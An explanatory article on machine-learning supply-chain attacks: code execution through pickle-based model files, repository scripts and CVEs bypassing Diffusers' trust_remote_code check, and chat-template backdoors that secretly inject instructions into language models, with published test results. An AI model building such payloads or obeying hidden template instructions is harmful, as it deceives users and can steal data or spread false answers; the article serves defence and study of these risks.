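# Supply chain attacks through machine-learning artifacts: pickle files, model loaders and deployment pipelines

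## What a model file is and how it travels from upload to production

A supply chain attack reaches its victims through something they obtained from a supplier. In machine learning, that is often a trained model. Training a large model is expensive, so engineers and companies often start from one that somebody else has trained. They find it on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a malware analysis that covered all of them.

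Opening a downloaded model can run code on the machine that opens it, although many people think of a model as data, a very large table of numbers. The *Security Policy* for PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, describes models as programs and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. TensorFlow's developers take the same position, and Apache Spark's *ml security* likens loading a model from an untrusted source to running a program downloaded from the internet.

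Some users may not realize that loading a model file can run code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents saw a short script that opens a PyTorch file with pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects, which can call functions as it loads. Only 28 named code execution as a concern, although 33 of the 53 gave machine learning or AI as their main field. The sample was small and recruited through social media and direct contact, so the exact share is not a reliable estimate for users in general.

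### The parts of a model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers in it. Training sets the values of these numbers, which are called weights. The architecture defines which operations there are and how they connect. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, calls the weights for a given architecture a "checkpoint". For example, BERT, an early language model from Google, is an architecture, and "bert-base-uncased" is one of its checkpoints. In everyday usage, both are called models.

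A configuration file records what the software needs to rebuild the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Models* shows that saving a model with Transformers writes two files, one with the configuration and one with the weights, and neither is much use without the other. The Python code that builds the layers usually comes from the library on the user's machine. A model with an unusual architecture may instead come with its own code, in files stored beside the weights, which the library runs if the user allows it.

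Language models also need a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number, because the network can only do arithmetic. BERT's tokenizer turns "Hello, I'm a single sentence!" into twelve numbers, including one at each end to mark where the text begins and ends. The chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into a single stretch of text for the model to read, with markers to show who is speaking. These markers differ from model to model, even when the models were trained from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Performance drops sharply when a model is given the wrong markers.

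How these parts are stored depends on the format. GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer, packs the weights and the chat template into a single file. Other formats keep the template in a separate file next to the weights. An "artifact" is any file that a machine-learning pipeline passes along, including all of these files and datasets. A payload is the attacker's code or instructions carried inside an artifact.

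### Saving and opening a model

A running program holds a model in memory as a set of objects that refer to one another. To store the model or send it elsewhere, the program has to convert those objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Deserialization is the reverse, in which another program reads the bytes and rebuilds the objects. The library code that deserializes a model is called the loader. PyTorch's loader is the function torch.load.

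The danger of loading a file depends on how much its format can express. A loader needs very few operations to read a format that holds only arrays of numbers. But if the format can describe almost any Python object, the loader has to find and run the code that builds that object, and the file determines which code that is. Python's *pickle* documentation prominently warns against opening pickle data that could have come from an untrusted source. It suggests JSON, a plain-text format for simple values, as a safer choice, because reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker run code.

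*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise ties a format's security to the range of operations it permits. Digregorio and colleagues note that a JSON file is harmless as text, but some loaders reconstruct code from it, which creates a risk similar to pickle's. Google's security team conceded that "models are code" while handling a bug report from Digregorio and colleagues.

The publisher of a model also has some influence over which loader its users run. Kellas and colleagues describe one engineer writing a program that trains and saves the model, and another writing a program that loads it with the same library. The second engineer learns which library to use from the model's documentation, which an attacker would also write when publishing a model.

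### From the training cluster to the inference server

Suppose a university group trains a language model that a bank later uses to answer customers' questions. The model's files pass through three stages: upload, loading and deployment. A payload in the files could do different things at each stage, because different software opens them under a different identity.

The upload stage begins with training, when a program running under the group's account on a shared cluster reads datasets and saves checkpoints at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. Resuming requires deserializing a checkpoint, so deserialization starts well before anyone outside the group sees the model. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers about safer loading, an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance attacked large training runs partly by planting code-execution exploits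 in model checkpoints.

When the model is finished, a member of the group logs in to the hub and uploads the files to a repository under their own name. Anyone can then load the model by typing the repository's name into a program. A credential is a password, key or access token that proves a user's identity to a computer system, and anyone who holds one with write access to the repository can replace the files.

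Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every uploaded file. It also scans pickle files to list the functions they would import. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that this scan reads the files' instructions without executing them, so it does not run any malicious code they contain.

In the loading stage, an engineer at the bank downloads the model, either directly from the hub or through a company mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of outside files. Copying a file does not run it. A mirror can also reject files. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, a guide from the vendor Cloudsmith, includes a rule that rejects any model the hub's scan has not marked as safe. The rule depends on the scan's accuracy, so it lets through any malicious model that the scan wrongly marks as safe.

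The usual Transformers command both downloads a model and opens it, so many engineers never see these as separate steps. The command fetches the files, builds a neural network with random weights and then replaces those weights with the downloaded ones. All of this runs on the engineer's laptop with the engineer's permissions, so a payload that runs here can do anything the engineer can, such as read files, use any cloud keys saved on the machine and connect to the bank's internal network.

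The bank will probably want to change the model before using it. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the bank's own documents, or convert it to a more compact format. Companies and hubs often leave such jobs to a worker, a machine or container that processes artifacts automatically. To convert a risky file to a safer format, the worker generally has to open the risky file first. Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security startup, showed this risk in Hugging Face's own conversion service. They built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the service's bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, and the bot could propose changes to other people's repositories.

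Fine-tuning also brings in more files from outside, such as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) summarises work by Hu and colleagues, who count fine-tuning workflows, adapters and prompt templates among the points where an attacker can inject something.

To deploy the finished model, the bank places it in an internal registry, its catalogue of approved models and versions. The registry may only store the files, but colleagues who fetch them from there have less reason to ask where they originally came from. A build system then packs the model into a container image, a bundle of software and files that any of the bank's servers can run. Packing does not require opening the model, but if the build also tests it, a payload can run with the build system's credentials,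 which may allow it to publish software across the company.

The last stop is the inference server, the program that keeps the model in memory and answers requests. It runs under a service account rather than a person's, often around the clock and near customer data. TorchServe, an inference server from the PyTorch project, takes models in an archive that can include Python code, which it executes. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe tells operators to audit the code or get it from a source they trust. By default the server accepts models from any web address, and running it in a container does not guarantee isolation from a malicious archive.

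A payload can wait until after the model has loaded. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points to recent attacks that act only during inference, when the model makes predictions, by misusing the library's legitimate functions. A model that loaded without incident on the engineer's laptop may therefore still be dangerous on the server.

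### Who the attacker is

Both papers by Digregorio and colleagues assume an outsider who can create, alter and distribute model files but has no prior access to the victim's machine. The 2025 paper also rules out any influence over the victim's settings. The attacker can post a file on a hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or send it privately, for example by email. The attacker aims to run commands of their choice on the victim's machine, with the permissions of whoever opened the file.

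An attacker may start with only a file, which is enough if someone can be persuaded to open it. One way to get it opened is typosquatting, which Kellas and colleagues list among the techniques carried over from ordinary software attacks. The attacker registers a name that resembles a well-known one and waits for people to mistype or misread it. A stolen account is more useful, because a malicious update then arrives from a publisher whom users already trust. The intern in the ByteDance case was already inside the company, so a defence that only checks files as they arrive from a public hub would have missed those checkpoints.

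The best evidence of attackers' motives comes from the malicious pickle models that researchers have found on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues mention payloads that collect details about the machine, steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer back to the attacker that accepts typed commands. The attacker can then use that computer to explore the rest of the network. Attackers also want computing power, and PyTorch's developers describe the specialised graphics processors in their own testing system as a lucrative target for misuse. Some attackers may want the model itself, to copy it or to change how it behaves. HiddenLayer's route through the conversion bot would have let an attacker replace other users' models.

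### Code payloads and poisoned weights

An attacker can also corrupt a model without putting code in the file. In an attack called poisoning, someone tampers with the training data, which can produce a model that works normally until a certain phrase appears and then gives a harmful answer. The file may be well formed, and the loader does nothing unusual with it. A format that stores only numbers doesn't prevent this attack, because the poisoned weights are themselves numbers.

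Digregorio and colleagues exclude poisoning from their threat model because it targets a model's predictions, whereas a code payload targets the computer. A sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system, can contain a code payload but can't correct a poisoned model's answers. Testing those answers may expose poisoning, but the model has to be loaded first, and by then a code payload may already have run.

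Chat templates fall between the two. Düzgün found templates on Hugging Face that add instructions to the conversation, hidden from the user. The software that runs GGUF models typically processes templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, so the template does no direct damage there. The harm comes when an AI agent with command-line access follows the hidden instructions, or when a person runs a command copied from the model's reply. These templates count as malicious artifacts even though the weights can be sound, because the attacker put the payload in the file.

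EvilModel, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites, hid malware in the low bits of a model's weights, where changes barely affect the numbers. Malware stored this way does nothing until other code extracts and runs it.

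## Why loading a pickle file can run code

A payload in a pickle file starts as soon as someone loads the file, unlike malware hidden in a model's weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for building an object, and Python carries them out in order. Some instructions call functions, which the file specifies by name.

### The pickle machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine". This machine is software inside Python with a fixed set of instructions, called opcodes. It runs the pickle's instructions once each, in order, until it reaches STOP, the instruction that ends every pickle.

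The machine works on a stack, a pile of objects where it adds and removes items only at the top. Some instructions push a new object onto the stack. Others take a few objects off, combine them and push the result back. At STOP, the machine takes the top object off the stack and returns it as the loaded object to the program that is loading the file.

Python's documentation lists the instructions in a small, harmless pickle that stores the tuple (1, 2). A tuple is a fixed sequence of values. One instruction pushes 1 onto a stack and the next pushes 2. TUPLE2 then replaces both numbers with the tuple, and STOP returns it.

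The machine also has a numbered store, the memo, for objects it will need again. If a list contains the same object twice, the machine builds the object once, puts it in the memo and fetches it for the second position. Without the memo, the loaded list would hold two separate copies.

Pickle instructions include no loops, conditions or arithmetic. They can call functions that already exist in Python but can't define new ones, so the statement in the source comments that there are no function calls is true only in a narrow sense.

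### The instructions that use outside code

The pickle machine has specific instructions for building numbers, text and lists. Most other objects belong to classes, which are types of object defined in Python's libraries or in a user's program. The machine can't build these without the code that defines them, so it also has instructions for finding a callable (a function or class that a program can call) in a module (a named collection of Python code) and calling it.

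| Instruction | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | The names of a module and a callable, written in the instruction | Imports the callable and pushes it onto the stack |
| STACK_GLOBAL | The same two names, taken from the stack | Imports the callable and pushes it onto the stack |
| REDUCE | A callable and a tuple of arguments | Calls the callable with those arguments and pushes the result |
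| NEWOBJ | A class and a tuple of arguments | Creates an instance of the class and pushes it |
| BUILD | An object and some saved data | Changes the object's attributes, or passes the data to the object's own restoring method |

GLOBAL and REDUCE together are enough to call a function. The pickle holds only the function's name, so the function has to exist on the machine that loads the file. This restricts an attacker very little, because every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands and others that run text as Python code. That code can contain the loops and conditions that the pickle machine lacks. The victim's program doesn't need to use the function either, because GLOBAL can find modules that the application has never imported (Slaviero, 2011, *Sour Pickles*).

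NEWOBJ and BUILD can also run code, though they look less dangerous. A class can define a \_\_setstate\_\_ method, which BUILD calls with the saved data. Python's documentation gives the example of a class that reads a text file line by line. Python can't pickle an open file, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number. On loading, \_\_setstate\_\_ reopens the named file and reads forward to the right line. This is a legitimate use, but it lets whoever wrote the pickle choose which file the loading machine opens.

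### Why objects need \_\_reduce\_\_

By default, Python saves the attributes of most objects, and on loading it creates an empty instance of the same class and restores them. This doesn't suit every class. Programmers write some classes in C, usually for speed, and these may keep their contents where Python can't see them as ordinary attributes. In older versions of the pickle format, most such classes had to supply their own instructions for rebuilding, according to *PEP 307*, a Python design document (van Rossum and Peters, 2003).

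A class supplies the instructions for rebuilding its objects through a method named \_\_reduce\_\_. The method usually returns a callable and a tuple of arguments, and calling the callable with those arguments should recreate the object. It can also return further data, such as attributes to restore after the call.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small machine-learning library. Its Tensor class holds an array of weights read from a file. When Python pickles a Tensor object, \_\_reduce\_\_ returns the file's name and a function that reads weights from a file. Loading the pickle calls that function, which reads the weights and recreates the object.

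Even plain data can require a function call. Older versions of the pickle format have no instruction for a bytes object (a raw sequence of bytes). When Python 3 writes a file in one of those versions, it saves the bytes "abc" as text, along with an instruction to call a function that converts the text to bytes. A ban on all calls would therefore break many harmless files.

An object's \_\_reduce\_\_ method runs on the machine that saves the object, and Python writes the method's return value into the file. When somebody later loads the file, the unpickler makes the call recorded there without running \_\_reduce\_\_ again. According to the source comments, the call is "supposed to" produce something like the original object, but the unpickler doesn't check whether it does.

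### A harmless example

Suppose someone defines a class whose \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns the function len and the text "abc", then saves an object of this class. The function len counts the characters in a text. In a recent version of the format, the file contains the instructions below, plus a few that record the version or store objects in the memo. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
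|---|---|
| Push the text "builtins" | "builtins" |
| Push the text "len" | "builtins", "len" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | the function len |
| Push the text "abc" | the function len, "abc" |
| TUPLE1 | the function len, ("abc",) |
| REDUCE | 3 |
| STOP | empty; the machine returns 3 |

The first two instructions push the names of a module, builtins, and a function in it, len. STACK_GLOBAL replaces the two names with the function itself. TUPLE1 wraps "abc" in a one-item tuple, because REDUCE takes a function's arguments as a tuple. REDUCE then calls len("abc") and pushes the result.

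Anyone who loads this file gets the number 3. They don't need the class, because its name isn't in the file. Python raises no error, since 3 is a valid object.

The user only loaded a file, and their program may not mention len. The person who made the file chose both the function and its argument, and the machine would have followed the same steps for any other function it could import. Python's documentation has a similar example with a function that passes a command to the operating system, although that command only prints "hello world".

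Python's built-in pickletools prints a list like the one above without executing it. For untrusted files, the documentation recommends pickletools over displaying the stored object, which requires loading the file.

### Pickle inside a PyTorch file

A PyTorch checkpoint doesn't look like a list of instructions, and most of it isn't one. Since version 1.6, PyTorch's torch.save function has by default written a ZIP archive, the same kind of container that people use to bundle documents. PyTorch's documentation describes the contents:

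- **data.pkl** is a pickle of the saved object, without the large blocks of numbers.
- **data/** is a folder of numbered files for those blocks.
- **byteorder** and **version** are short entries that describe how to read the rest.

For a typical model, data.pkl contains the names of the layers, the shape of each array and a reference to the block that holds the array's values. In a checkpoint of several gigabytes, nearly all the bytes are plain numbers in the data folder, but an attacker only needs to change the much smaller pickle.

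A normal checkpoint also contains many calls. PyTorch rebuilds each array by calling one of its own functions with the block of numbers and the shape as arguments. Whether a file is malicious therefore depends on which functions it calls and with what arguments, not on whether REDUCE appears in data.pkl.

Like PyTorch's format, dill and joblib are built on pickle, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. Joblib is common among users of scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, and handles large arrays more efficiently than pickle. Dill can save some objects that pickle can't, such as unnamed functions. An attacker can insert a call into either format in the same way.

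### What happens when the file opens

In the usual procedure, shown in PyTorch's documentation, a program calls torch.load to get a dictionary of named arrays, then copies the arrays into a new model. The model can make predictions only after these steps.

A payload in data.pkl runs while torch.load is unpickling the file, before the function returns anything. The user therefore can't discover that the file contains the wrong model until after the payload has run, and loading the file just to see the layer names runs it too. An error later in the pickle doesn't undo calls already made. Weights-only mode, the default since PyTorch 2.6, can prevent the payload from running by limiting which callables a file may use.

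The pickle machine is part of the Python interpreter, so the call runs inside the user's program. The operating system treats it the same as a call the user wrote, so the payload has the user's permissions.

*From .pth to p0wned*, an analysis by the security company Rapid7, describes several malicious PyTorch files that one account had uploaded to Hugging Face. Loading one with torch.load was enough to run commands that downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, which is room for at most 123 weights at four bytes each, so they can't have contained a useful model.

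A more careful attacker would include a model that works. The pickle machine can discard the result of a call and continue with the next instruction, so the same file can run a payload and then build the model the user expected. Casey and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a call that lists the files in the current folder and showed the original and modified instructions side by side.

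### Payloads that change the model

The trojan in Rapid7's files acts on the computer as soon as a file loads. A payload can instead alter the model that the loader returns. Loading then appears normal, and the harm comes later, when people use the model.

The security company Trail of Bits calls this technique Sleepy Pickle in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (June 2024). The company argues that the technique is useful to attackers because an ordinary payload arrives on a machine they have never seen, where a firewall or sandbox may limit what it can do. The model, however, is certain to be there, and the application will pass users' data through it.

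A Sleepy Pickle payload can change the model in memory in two ways. It can overwrite some of the weights, which changes what the model has learned, or it can replace one of the model's methods, such as the function that produces an answer, with the attacker's version. The new method can read every input to the model and edit every output. Python allows a running program to replace methods, and programmers do it for ordinary reasons too.

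Trail of Bits built three demonstrations:

- **False medical advice.** The researchers prepared a small change to the weights of GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The change made the model treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact while keeping its other knowledge intact. They used a modified form of ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model. The payload added less than 0.1% to the size of the file, and it checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
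- **Theft of user data.** The payload replaced the model's inference function with one that recorded what users submitted. When a document contained a secret word, the model returned all the recorded data in its answer. An attacker could collect the data simply by using the application like any other customer, so a firewall would see only normal traffic.
- **Phishing.** In an application that summarises web pages, the altered function added malicious links to the summaries. Users who trusted the summary might then click on them.

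The company built all three itself as proofs of concept, and the article reports no victims. They show that a code payload can have the same effect as poisoned weights. But because the payload is code, a data-only format would stop it.

Trail of Bits says that a static comparison can't detect the changes to the model. The payload changes the weights only in memory, after Python has read them, so the weights in the downloaded file still match those in the original release. Saving the file again or scanning the disk afterwards won't help if the check reads the same unchanged weights.

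The company also says that the attack leaves no trace on disk. This is true of the altered model, but the payload's malicious instructions are still in the pickle file, and someone who lists the file's instructions may notice the extra call. The file's checksum, a short number computed from all of its bytes, would also differ from that of a clean original. If the attacker published the model in the first place, though, there is no clean original to compare it with.

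Trail of Bits notes that a payload in a pickle file that contains no model can still corrupt a model that the same program loads from another file. This is harder to defend against because the model's own file could match its official checksum. A team that checks its models but not its other pickles, such as saved datasets or preprocessing settings, would miss the attack.

### Two decades of warnings

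An attacker doesn't need to put code in a pickle file if the file can call functions that are already on the machine. The documentation for Python 1.5.2 said that pickle's not storing code objects "avoids the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module* (Epler, July 2002) quotes that passage and contains an exploit for Python 2.1 and earlier.

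For a time, Python also tried to check the calls. Before calling a function, it looked for a mark that declared the function safe for unpickling (loading a pickle). *3.14.6 Security*, a section in an old edition of the Python manual, explained that this check would stop a pickle from calling a function that deletes files. The same section already warned against loading data of dubious origin. Its example was a module in Python's own library that unpickled any web cookie it received. Cookies come from the visitor's browser, so any visitor could send a malicious one.

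The checks didn't last. In January 2003 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, proposed removing them and called loading pickles from an untrusted source "insane". In *new features for 2.3?*, he told other developers on their mailing list that he had not written pickling with safety in mind (van Rossum, 2003). He thought that nobody had seriously looked for holes in it, and that some might be impossible to close without redesigning the whole system.

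Later that month, van Rossum and Peters made the decision official. They wrote that the checks gave "a false sense of security" because nobody had done the audit needed to show that they worked, and because bugs in Python 2.2 made them easy to get around. They thought it better for people to know a format is insecure than to trust protections nobody had examined thoroughly. Python 2.3 replaced all the checks with a warning.

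Kellas and colleagues date the publicity about these dangers to Slaviero's 2011 paper, although the exchanges above are older. Slaviero studied in detail what an attacker could do, when most public examples were very simple. He described the ability to call functions as a "known flaw that moonlights as a powerful feature". He had met developers who didn't know about the warning or didn't believe that anyone could alter their stored pickles.

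### Why a patch can't fix it

The pickle machine is designed to import functions and call them, so this behavior isn't the kind of unintended behavior that a security patch normally corrects. PyTorch's developers take a similar view of their own library. In *SECURITY.md*, they tell people who report security problems that the risks listed in PyTorch's advice on secure use, including running untrusted models, don't count as vulnerabilities.

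Without GLOBAL and REDUCE, pickle would be much safer, but it could no longer load most of the objects people use it for. Removing them would also break old files. Python's developers promise that the meaning of an instruction never changes and that new versions can read every old pickle, so they can add instructions but not remove them.

Python lets programmers change how names are looked up when loading a pickle file. They can replace the lookup function, find_class, with one that accepts only a short list of callables. Weights-only loading and PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, both restrict callables in this general way. Both still require working out which functions a legitimate model needs, and these differ between libraries.

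### Why machine learning used pickle anyway

Pickle was already available to machine-learning researchers because it comes with Python, the field's main language, and it lets them save nearly any object with one line of code. PyTorch's predecessor, Torch, used the language Lua and had a file format that its developers wrote from scratch. PyTorch relies on pickle instead, according to a reply in *Is new serialization format documented?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum. The reply's writer said this made saving robust and consistent with Python's standards but gave up some control over the format and compatibility with Lua, and didn't think the choice was worth changing.

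Researchers also wanted to save more than weights. Casey and colleagues note that PyTorch can store a model's architecture, its training state and its callbacks, which are functions that run at certain points during training. Safetensors, a format that holds only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, can't store an architecture or callbacks. Pickle is more convenient for somebody who wants to pause a training run and resume it later.

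The risk is small when the same person writes a pickle file and reads it back, and the warning about untrusted data hardly applies. It applies much more when people download checkpoints from strangers, but the command for loading them is the same.

Safer ways to store plain weights existed. The forum reply suggests HDF5, a format for large numerical datasets, to anyone who needs to move weights from Python to Lua. Hugging Face released safetensors only in September 2022, more than ten years after Slaviero's paper. By then PyTorch users had years of pickle checkpoints and a lot of code written to load them.

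## Code that runs from repository scripts, configuration files and chat templates

A company that bans pickle files can still run a stranger's code when it loads a model. Python files stored with the weights may contain malicious code, and some model formats store functions without using pickle. A chat template can also add hidden instructions that the model follows.

### Python files beside the weights

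If Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't include a model's architecture yet, the publisher can write the missing class in a Python file, upload it beside the weights and name it in the configuration's `auto_map` entry. When the library follows that entry, it downloads the file and imports it. Importing a Python file runs the statements in it, so a payload can run before the library has read any weights.

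Diffusers, the company's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has a similar feature. An object called a pipeline coordinates the components of an image generator. A repository can supply its own pipeline code and name it in the configuration, as Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger*, a report from the security company Zafran.

The trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default, controls whether the loader may run code from a model repository. If a repository needs its own code, the loader stops with an error message containing a link to the file, a suggestion to inspect it and a request to set trust_remote_code to True. With the setting on, the code runs as an ordinary part of the program. It can read files, use saved credentials and connect to the network, because the setting doesn't restrict which functions the code calls or sandbox it.

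Users have good reasons to turn the setting on. The library can't load the model without it, and most publishers who include code do so because their architecture is new. The error message also gives the exact setting needed to clear it. Changing the setting takes a few seconds, while reading several hundred lines of someone else's Python takes much longer. If a team puts the setting in a shared loading script, it applies to every model later loaded with that script.

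A repository can store its weights in safetensors and still include Python code. A scan of the weights file will correctly find nothing harmful, but the Python code can run with all the user's permissions.

### Flaws that ran code without permission

In 2026 researchers found several ways to run repository code in Diffusers while trust_remote_code was off. These fall under three CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities. All the flaws came from the same weakness in how the library divided its work.

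While downloading the repository, the library read the configuration, checked whether the repository called for custom code and stopped if the user hadn't allowed it. A different part of the library then read the configuration again from disk, worked out which Python file to use and imported it without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore run code by making the library find a custom file in the later step that it hadn't found in the earlier one. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

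CVE-2026-44827 (severity 8.8 out of 10) came from a filename error. Users can request custom pipeline code by giving its name when they load a model. If a user gave no name, the loader still constructed a filename and looked for that file in the repository, but the check handled the missing name differently and ignored the file. An attacker could include a working pipeline alongside malicious code in the file, so the user would still get a functioning image generator. The attack required no change to the configuration file. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* lists version 0.37.0 as vulnerable.

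CVE-2026-45804 (score 7.5) depended on timing. The library fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and by default each request got the newest version. If the publisher changed the repository between the requests, the library checked the old configuration but used the new one. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in local tests. An attacker couldn't reliably target a chosen victim in that time, but changing a popular repository might affect some of the people downloading it. The attack didn't work on anyone who already had all the files on disk, because the library then skipped the second request.

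CVE-2026-44513, also scored 8.8, covers three variants that a GitHub user named Vancir reported:

- The user loaded a model from one repository and pipeline code from another. The check looked for the code only in the model's repository and found none.
- The user loaded a model from a local folder and pipeline code from the hub. The check was part of the download function, which the library didn't call for a local model.
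- The user loaded a local model whose configuration named custom code for one of its components. Again the library skipped the download function and the check with it.

These variants worked even when the user had explicitly set trust_remote_code to False, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44513 Diffusers*. The third variant matters most for companies that keep internal copies of outside models, because they may copy a repository once and then load it from disk on many machines, none of which would have made the check.

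All three entries affect versions before 0.38.0. That release moved the check to the point where the library imports a Python file, which every route has to pass through. On 19 March 2026, Zaban and Shani reported the flaws they had found. They date the release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026) gives 1 May in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Zaban and Shani published their detailed report on 27 July, so users had almost three months to update before the method became widely known.

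Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, but this overstates the number of people at risk because automated systems often install the same library repeatedly. There is also no good evidence that criminals used the flaws. The entry for CVE-2026-45804 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists its exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration exists.

Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who turn on trust_remote_code. The library records the repository's version when it fetches the configuration, but some parts of the library didn't use that version when they later fetched the Python file. A publisher could change the code in between, and the user would run a different version from the one they had reviewed. The library prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file but runs it anyway. Hugging Face's security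 team has acknowledged the flaw.

In June, Underhill (2026) reported another Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code, in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*.

### Formats that store operations as well as weights

Some formats save a model's operations together with its weights. Keras, a neural-network library often used with TensorFlow, offers a Lambda layer, in which a programmer can put a Python function. Saving the model can also save the function's compiled code. Anyone who runs the model then runs that function each time data passes through the layer. Keras has a safe mode that refuses to load such layers, but like the check in Diffusers, it helps only if it covers every way a file can cause code to run.

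Attackers seem to use Keras much less than PyTorch. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that when the security company JFrog scanned Hugging Face in 2024, 95% of the models it flagged used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. The split partly reflects how many models of each type were on the hub, and some of the flagged models may have been other researchers' tests.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations with data flowing between them. Most of the operations are arithmetic, but a graph can also include TensorFlow operations that read and write files. According to Cloudsmith, Protect AI's scanner ModelScan checks pickle, SavedModel and Keras's older H5 format for unsafe code.

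TorchScript and ONNX limit what code a model can contain. TorchScript stores a PyTorch model as a program in a limited subset of Python, which PyTorch runs in its own interpreter. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, stores a graph of operators from a published list. An ONNX model can also refer to custom operators, but the user has to install the code for those separately.

### How a chat template hides text from the user

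Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language that web developers also use. The software that runs the model applies the template before every reply. The template arranges the messages and may add a system message with general instructions for the model.

The user sees the messages in the chat window but not the full text that the template builds from them. If the template adds a malicious instruction to the system message, the model receives it without the user's knowledge. Filters that look for malicious instructions in the user's message won't catch it, because it is in the system message.

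Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack on GGUF files in July 2025. It also warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template on the hub's website, so reading it there isn't a reliable check of the file.

The attacker can make the extra instruction appear only when the user writes a certain phrase. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a precise rule for this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Let m be a conversation and T(m) the text that the original template makes from it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase t and an instruction p. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

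- T′(m) is p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains t.
- T′(m) is exactly T(m) in all other cases.

The model's weights are unchanged, and without the trigger phrase it receives the same text as the original, so it behaves the same way. A company could test it on thousands of questions and find nothing wrong unless one of them contained the phrase. An attacker can target people in a certain job by choosing a phrase they often use, which also makes the attack likely to start without further action by the attacker.

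*BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same idea to text classification. Its template puts the attacker's instruction in the system prompt, and the attack needs no training.

### Running code and steering a model

A malicious template can run code on the server as well as add instructions. Jinja2 is written in Python, and without a sandbox a template can reach Python itself and, through it, the operating system. The package llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models from Python, had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) until version 0.2.72, released in 2024. Template injection in a dataset's configuration was one of two ways into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026, according to Techscoop's *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*.

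A sandboxed template engine can prevent a malicious chat template from running arbitrary code, but not from adding instructions to the model's prompt. Adding instructions requires only the conditions and loops that legitimate templates use, so even a fully patched engine processes the template normally.

If a coding agent has permission to use the command line, a hidden instruction can lead to the same result as a payload in a pickle file.

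### How well hidden instructions work

Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the attack from any effect of the phrase itself.

In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered "a priest" with the original template but "a doctor" when the attack was active.

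In another test, the instruction was to include a certain web address in the answer. The researchers tried the address as visible text, in a comment that a browser wouldn't display, and in encoded form. They also used two existing benchmarks for AI agents to test whether the template could make an agent carry out the attacker's task. One of them, AgentDojo, covers banking, travel, office and messaging tasks.

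| Outcome | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | About 90% | 14.8% |
| Visible web address in the answer | 0% | 90% |
| Address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded address | 0% | 67% |
| AgentDojo: attacker's task done, GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| AgentDojo: attacker's task done, Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| AgentDojo: attacker's task done, Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |

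The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80% for the web address, which is true of the visible and hidden versions but not the encoded one. The results barely changed between four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), although the researchers compared the engines on only three models. Each engine runs the same template before inference, so large differences would have been surprising.

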